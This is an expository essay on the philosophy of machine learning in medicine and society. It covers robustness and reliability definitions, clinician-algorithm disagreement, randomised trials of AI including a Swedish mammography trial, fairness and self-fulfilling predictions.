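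Cohen and colleagues (2025), whom Stein and Raidl cite on the difficulty of the problem, have already made some progress of this kind. They derived equations for a smoothed version of the path that the weights take, and in their experiments these equations accurately predicted the long-run course of training.

Learning also probably does not require as much sensitivity as networks now show. A network must respond to its data to learn anything, but that does not mean one imperceptible change must alter half of its predictions. Stein and Raidl deny that learning opacity comes from cognitive limitation, which is hard to reconcile with their idea of pragmatic understanding, because what a scientist can foresee without calculating surely depends in part on the scientist.

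It is more plausible to claim only that nobody will be able to predict the path of each weight in a large network without running the training. Researchers could still learn a lot about how fast training goes and what kind of solution it reaches.

### What it means for a model to be robust

People rely on many things they do not understand, so a model's reliability might be easier to establish than its inner workings. The obvious way to establish reliability is to test the model, but good test results often do not hold in practice. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did as well as certified specialists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Engineers would say the system lacked robustness, but they use that word for many different things.

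Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a single definition. Freiesleben, like Grote, was at the cluster. To call something robust, they argue, one has to name a *target* that should stay stable, a *modifier* that may change, a *domain* of changes to consider and a *tolerance* for how far the target may move. The target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m \text{ in the domain.}$$

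The expression $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier $M$ to $m$, $d$ measures the resulting change in the target, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Robustness is a causal notion because it depends on what would happen to the target if someone intervened.

The main example is a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 90% accurate at the hospital that developed it, and that a loss of three percentage points is tolerable. It is 89% and 88% accurate on two other makes of scanner, but only 80% accurate on an old one. The model is robust across the first two scanners but not across all three, however rare the old one is. But an estimate of uncertainty would give the old scanner little weight because it is rare. Engineers could try to improve the model by adding training images with altered backgrounds.

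If the hospital keeps its scanner but uses the model to decide whom to treat first, patients who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere. Using the model would then make the patient population different from the one it was trained on. Engineers can retrain it on the patients who still come, but the new version may drive away others. The scanner test does not measure this effect.

Generalisation, in the standard sense, is low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, such as further X-rays from the same scanner and the same kind of patient. Freiesleben and Grote consider it necessary but insufficient. A model that guesses at random is perfectly stable because it does equally badly everywhere, so robustness is worth examining only in a model that already works. Researchers also speak of "out-of-distribution" generalisation, but they don't specify which distributions they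 mean or how large a loss is acceptable. The definition of robustness requires specifying both. It also applies to targets other than accuracy, and Stein and Raidl propose using it to test whether explanations of training still hold when the data change, since such a test is missing.

A developer can make a model count as robust under this definition by leaving the old scanner out of the domain. Freiesleben and Grote accept that the choice of domain depends on context, since every model fails under some change. But developers have to state their choice, so a doctor who still uses the old scanner can object. The measure $d$ also needs care, because an ordinary distance would count a model as not robust for doing much *better* on a new scanner. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that researchers have no theoretical justification for measuring robustness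 by accuracy, and proposes another metric. Freiesleben and Grote's definition can accommodate such a metric but doesn't help in choosing one.

### What justifies relying on a model

In *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask when a model's good performance during development gives people a reason to rely on it in use. Sullivan, then at Utrecht, was the only one of the three outside the cluster.

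The clearest answer comes from statistics. If developers set aside $N$ randomly drawn cases and use them only once, after they have chosen the model, then the success rate $\hat A$ on those cases is a good guide to the true accuracy $A$. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard results to which the authors appeal, gives

$$P\big(|\hat A-A|\ge\delta\big)\le 2e^{-2N\delta^2}.$$

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the test result is off by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. This holds even if nobody understands how the network learned. But the guarantee fails if developers look at the test cases while choosing the model, or if the model is later used on data from a different distribution. Researchers then have to work by trial and error, combining outside data, knowledge of the field and repeated retraining.

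A doctor or judge also has to combine the model's output with other evidence, so accuracy is not all that matters. Computational reliabilism, a theory philosophers first developed for computer simulations, is meant to cover this too. It holds that people are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs, even if no one has examined its internal workings. The theory's four safeguards are formal checks and benchmarks, tests of robustness, a record of successful use and expert judgment.

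Grote, Genin and Sullivan think that the theory may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Experts can vouch for a model only if their field has agreed on standards for using one, and machine learning tends to disrupt those standards. For example, scholars dispute how far judges should rely on an algorithm's risk estimates. The objection seems weaker where a prediction can soon be checked independently of the model, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. It is stronger where a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, since a court that detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released.

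Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to see whether explanations of its outputs would expose the flaw. A test on similar photographs would not have revealed it. However, post-hoc explanation methods can also be unreliable, so users need a reason to rely on the explanation as well as on the model. Grote, Genin and Sullivan suggest that the need for transparency may depend on what the model is used for.

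### Models without a single task

All of these tests depend on a model having a defined task, but developers can adapt a foundation model to many different tasks. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out that if the training data include most of the internet, it is unclear whether any test data are unseen, or what would count as outside the training distribution. If the model has no fixed range of uses, nobody can estimate its performance precisely either. Grote, Freiesleben and the neuroscientist Berens addressed the problem in medicine in *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* (2024), a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

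The 2023 definition is difficult to apply to a foundation model because the model has as many targets as it has tasks, and its domain includes anything a user might type. One can still apply the definition to a particular use, such as summarising discharge letters at one hospital, but a certificate for that use would not cover other uses.

Patrick Xian, Reza Abbasi-Asl and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reached a similar view in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025). They want developers to write down in advance which kinds of robustness matter for a task and then test for those. The kinds they list include robustness to attacks that barely existed for older diagnostic models, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model processes. They also allow for robustness on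 average, whereas Freiesleben and Grote count every change in the domain equally. Nearly a third of the more than 50 models the team examined had undergone no robustness tests, according to UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI*.

A model that generates text can also be wrong in more ways than a classifier, whose output either matches the correct label or doesn't. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review of the field, distinguishes generated statements that contradict medical knowledge, the user's question or the model's own earlier text, all of which can sound plausible. Regulators have been slow to adapt. Healthcare Dive reported in 2025 that single-task tools were getting clearance in the United States, but guidelines for broader models were still missing.

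*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* surveys how people grade these systems and supports the idea of separate standards for separate uses. It finds that clinical work most needs medical validity and sound logic, and public health most needs answers that people can understand and safely act on. As language models become agents that carry out tasks, the paper calls for evaluators to examine how a system reasons and chooses its actions as well as its final output. A record of correct outputs, on which computational reliabilism relies, would then no longer be enough.

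## Medicine, fairness and predictions that change people's lives

Doctors have to make decisions about their patients even if nobody has settled how reliable their software is. Grote and Berens took up this problem in "On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare" (2020). Grote was the main author, and Berens wrote the section on the technology.

### When the doctor and the algorithm disagree

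In their example, a doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease. An algorithm reports a different disease with similar confidence but gives no reasons, so she can only keep her diagnosis or adopt the algorithm's. If a colleague disagreed with her, the two could compare what they had seen, and people are good at finding mistakes in each other's arguments.

Philosophers disagree about what equally competent people should do when their opinions conflict. On the Equal Weight View, each should become less confident, while on the Steadfast View, each may keep their opinion. Grote and Berens do not choose between these views. They say it seems reasonable for a doctor, especially a novice, to defer to the algorithm, because it has probably learned from many experts' diagnoses. But they think people should defer only to a source they have good reason to consider better placed than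 themselves. A doctor cannot establish this about an opaque system, particularly since such systems are often overconfident.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's mole is harmless, an algorithm diagnoses melanoma, and these are the only two possibilities. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) describe one way to combine two such opinions, which amounts to averaging the probabilities. If the doctor gives melanoma 20% and the algorithm gives it 80%, the average is 50%. But if the algorithm is overconfident, and is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80%, the average should be 40%. The doctor cannot tell which average is correct, but either is ample reason for a biopsy, which will settle the diagnosis. The disagreement is much harder to handle when no such test exists or treatment cannot wait.

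Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, count Grote and Berens among those who want doctors to defer to AI. One sentence in Grote and Berens's 2020 paper fits that reading, but they also express doubts there about whether deference is justified. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to wait and monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding again. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open, and neither recommendation is necessarily a mistake. Unlike whether a mole is malignant, the right treatment here depends partly on which risks the patient is willing to take. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that doctors should work out what kind of disagreement they have before they defer, overrule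 the system or ask a colleague.

Fear of blame may push a doctor to follow the algorithm whatever the evidence. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its record, but if she wrongly overrules it, she seems to have ignored evidence. Grote and Berens therefore expect algorithms to encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what is easiest to justify afterwards. The developer and a hospital that pressed the doctor to use the system may also have contributed to an error, so nobody is fully to blame. Some ethicists propose collective responsibility for such cases, but Grote and Berens think it is unclear how the law could apply this.

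A patient can hardly give informed consent if her doctor does not know how certain a diagnosis is or what it is based on. A system that ranks treatments by expected survival may also conflict with the wishes of someone who would rather suffer less. Patients from groups that are rare in the training data may get less accurate diagnoses, and Grote and Berens suggest compensating them, for example with a compulsory second opinion. They also expect a hospital that adopts an algorithm to adopt the definition of disease implicit in the algorithm's training data, which may come from another country. They consider none of this a decisive reason to keep machine learning out of medicine.

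### What a trial has to show

Randomised trials are needed to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use an algorithm. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) cited a count of only seven completed trials in real clinics. They wanted more, but argued that randomisation would not by itself make the results trustworthy.

Randomly assigning patients ensures that those who get AI-assisted care are not systematically younger or healthier than the others, but it does not prevent systematic differences between their doctors. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote cite, inexperienced doctors gained a lot from AI support, while experienced ones gained little and did worse if they gave up a diagnosis they had been confident about. Most of the seven trials had only four to eight doctors. If a coin toss decided whether each of three senior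 and three junior doctors always worked with AI or never did, there would be a one in eight chance that all three seniors worked with it. Genin and Grote prefer to randomise each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without AI and researchers can compare her results under the two conditions.

Doctors who know they are in a comparison may also try to beat the machine, or relax and rely on it. Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this in a trial of AI for finding polyps during colonoscopy. They gave the control group a sham system that flagged bubbles and faeces, and an observer pointed out the alerts in both groups with a laser. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI assistance with deliberate distraction, which exaggerates the benefit and puts patients at needless risk. They suggest that a senior colleague could supervise the control group instead,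 although AI would then have to beat two doctors working together.

Their other worries concern what the trials measure. A system may find more polyps that would never have harmed anyone, which may lead to unnecessary treatment. Short trials mostly measure how doctors perform while they are still getting used to the software. In the long run, junior doctors who rely on it may never become as skilled as the senior doctors who tested it.

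In *Randomised controlled trials in medical AI*, written at the lab and published two weeks earlier, Grote (2021) argues that trials of AI need different methods from drug trials and that these methods create ethical problems of their own. He discusses the principles of informed consent, fairness and clinical equipoise, which requires real uncertainty among experts about which group will do better. The sham system connects the two papers, because blinding the doctors made the comparison fairer in one respect but exposed patients to false alerts that could not help them.

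A much larger trial has since tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, randomly assigning about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. In one group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates.

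The trial addresses several of the worries. Radiologists used the software on real patients instead of competing with it, and over 20 months they had time to get used to it. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, so the AI passed roughly the severe test that Genin and Grote had described. The researchers excluded only 19 women after randomisation, which leaves little room for the bias that arises when patients drop out because a system rejects their images.

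The trial's results only partly address the worry about unnecessary treatment. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. This rate is a better indicator of women's health than the number of cancers found, because it includes cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI was not appreciably worse, which was what it was designed to test, but the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

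These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the percentages above, they imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised the detection rate from 73.8% to 78%. Most of the improvement in that rate could therefore have come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

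It is also compatible with finding dangerous cancers years earlier. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports fewer such cancers in the AI group in the two years after screening, which supports this more hopeful reading. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers if the software caught them early. It will take even longer to learn whether fewer women die.

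The trial has other limitations. Only the women were blinded, so the radiologists knew when they were using AI. The trial tested sorting and detection support together, so it can't show which of them helped. Its results are averaged over all radiologists, so they don't show whether novices and experts benefited equally, and the trial was too short to show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the evidence also comes from one country and one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. Trials of AI have become more common elsewhere in medicine. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86, of which 81% reported positive primary results.

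### Whether questions of knowledge come first

In 2021 Grote dealt with the methods and the ethics of trials separately, but in *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* (2024) he argues that questions of knowledge should come before ethical ones. He calls a medical model a "cognitive intervention" because it acts on what doctors and patients believe, whereas a drug acts on the body. Doctors and patients find it hard to draw the right conclusions from a model, and Grote thinks many of the ethical problems start there. He therefore wants ethicists to find the question of knowledge within each moral problem and look for norms that answer it. He applies this approach to trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness.

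In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz use responsibility to illustrate the idea. Ethicists worry that nobody will be answerable for a wrong diagnosis if an algorithm contributed to it. Grote thinks it is more useful to settle in advance how doctors should combine their judgment with the algorithm's and resolve disagreements. For the suspected melanoma, a hospital could require a biopsy whenever either the doctor or the algorithm puts the probability of melanoma above some threshold. The doctor would then know what to do, and it would be easier to tell afterwards whether she had done it.

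Genin also thinks that better methods can solve moral problems, but he gives neither ethics nor method priority because he thinks each depends on the other. In his slides *Morals and Methodology*, he discusses an old conflict about randomised trials. A doctor should not recommend a treatment that she thinks is probably worse, yet a trial assigns treatments by chance. Many ethicists consider this conflict tragic but unavoidable if we are to gain medical knowledge. Genin asks what exactly randomisation provides and whether another method could provide it without the conflict.

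The strongest objection to Grote's priority is that standards of evidence already contain moral judgments. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as performing a needless biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the probability $p$ of melanoma satisfies

$$20p>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, } p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx 5\%.$$

If missing one is only five times as bad, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. A patient whose risk is 10% should have the biopsy in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same. To choose a threshold, the hospital has to decide how bad each mistake is. Better data would not settle that, or how much weight to give the fears of the patient with the blood clot.

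Grote and Buchholz partly anticipate this. They accept that models are not free of values and claim only that some apparent moral choices disappear on closer inspection. Their main example is the choice between an accurate model and one that people can understand. Sometimes engineers can build a model that is both, and sometimes the model's purpose makes one clearly more important. They allow that other cases may have no such solution. Grote's thesis is therefore good advice about where to look first, but it does not show that we can always answer the questions about knowledge without answering questions about ethics.

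### Fairness in a setting

Algorithmic fairness seems a natural place to apply that advice, since much of the research is about statistical measures that compare a model's errors between groups. In *Fairness as adequacy*, Grote (2024, first published online in 2023) instead judges a model by whether it is fit for its purpose in the setting where it is used.

A model might detect eye disease equally well in two districts, but patients in the first see a specialist within a week, while those in the second wait nine months and some lose their sight. Measures based on error rates would show no difference between the districts. But if the purpose is to prevent blindness, the model serves the second district badly, and the remedy may be to hire a specialist there instead of changing the model.

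This approach considers facts that error rates leave out, but its verdict depends on how someone describes the purpose. A benefits office's model could be adequate for cutting costs and still treat claimants unjustly. Evaluators therefore have to ask the moral question of whether the purpose is defensible.

In work from Genin's group, Zezulka and Genin studied long-term unemployment in 2024. According to Grote and Buchholz's summary of the study, Zezulka and Genin want public agencies to estimate how people would fare under each possible policy. These estimates matter because an agency's decisions can change the outcomes that its model predicts.

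### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call this effect performativity. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) consider it a general feature of predictions about social life. Ahlers, the lab's third philosopher in its later years, has studied predictions that bring about what they predict. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that research on fairness has concentrated on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to such predictions. They think self-fulfilling predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use predictions.

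A hypothetical job centre shows how a harmful prediction can look accurate. It has 500 places on a training course and 1,000 clients, half of whom have a long gap in their employment history. The table gives the share of each group who would still be unemployed after a year.

| Clients | With the course | Without the course |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with a gap | 35% | 70% |
| 500 without a gap | 40% | 50% |

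In the past, the centre gave the course to people without a gap. A model trained on its records therefore predicts 70% unemployment for people with a gap and 40% for those without. The centre decides that people with a gap are poor prospects and again gives all the places to those without. A year later, 350 people with a gap and 200 without one are unemployed, as predicted.

If the centre had given the course to people with a gap, 175 of them and 250 of the others would have been unemployed, a total of 425 instead of 550. The accurate prediction therefore helped to keep 125 people out of work. The better policy would also have made the model look wrong, because the model predicted 70% unemployment for people with a gap and only 35% of them would have been unemployed. Checking predictions against outcomes cannot reveal this problem. The centre needs to know what would have happened under the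 other policy, which it could learn from a trial or a careful causal analysis of its records.

Predictions can also make themselves come true in medicine. If doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients whom a model expects to die soon, some of those patients will die sooner as a result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that decisions based on a model can harm patients even if the model still distinguishes well between high and low risk after doctors start using it. Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia patients whose low risk rating from a model can mislead the staff who decide how urgently to treat them.

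In an earlier paper, *Making a Murderer* (2023), Khosrowi and van Basshuysen examined scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If a high score leads to detention, and the defendant loses their job and home as a result, the score may help to cause the crime it predicts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want developers and users to explain how such a tool interacts causally with the institutions around it, not just how the model computes its score. Their later paper with Ahlers is mainly a call for research and does not establish how often predictions cause harm in this way.

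### Ethics guidelines and binding rules

There were already many proposals for what developers owe other people when the lab opened. Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He put a first version online in early 2019, shortly before the lab began work, and *Minds and Machines* published the final version in February 2020, when he was a fellow.

About 80% of the guidelines called for accountability, privacy and fairness. Hagendorff noticed that these are the demands engineers can most easily turn into technical tasks. The guidelines contained much less about political abuse such as automated propaganda, the lack of diversity among AI researchers, the energy that AI uses, or the poorly paid people who label its training data.

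Hagendorff thought that the guidelines changed little, chiefly because developers suffered no consequences for ignoring them. He cited an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018) with 63 students and 105 professional software developers. Participants told to consider a professional code of ethics made much the same decisions as the others. The experiment used short written scenarios, so it cannot show how a code affects developers when an employer builds it into daily work. Hagendorff also noted that companies had commercial reasons to put speed before ethics, and that guidelines helped them argue that legislation was unnecessary. He wanted ethicists to engage with technical details and encourage a sense of responsibility in developers, and he also wanted legal rules and independent audits.

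The European Union has since added binding rules in its AI Act of 2024. Besides giving people a right to an explanation, the Act bans certain uses of AI, including predicting solely from a profile of someone that they will commit a crime. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act also covers some of what the guidelines neglected. It requires labels on deepfakes and makes developers of general-purpose models document their energy use, but it does little for the people who label data. High-risk systems must let the people in charge override the output, but a doctor who disagrees with an algorithm must still decide when to do so.
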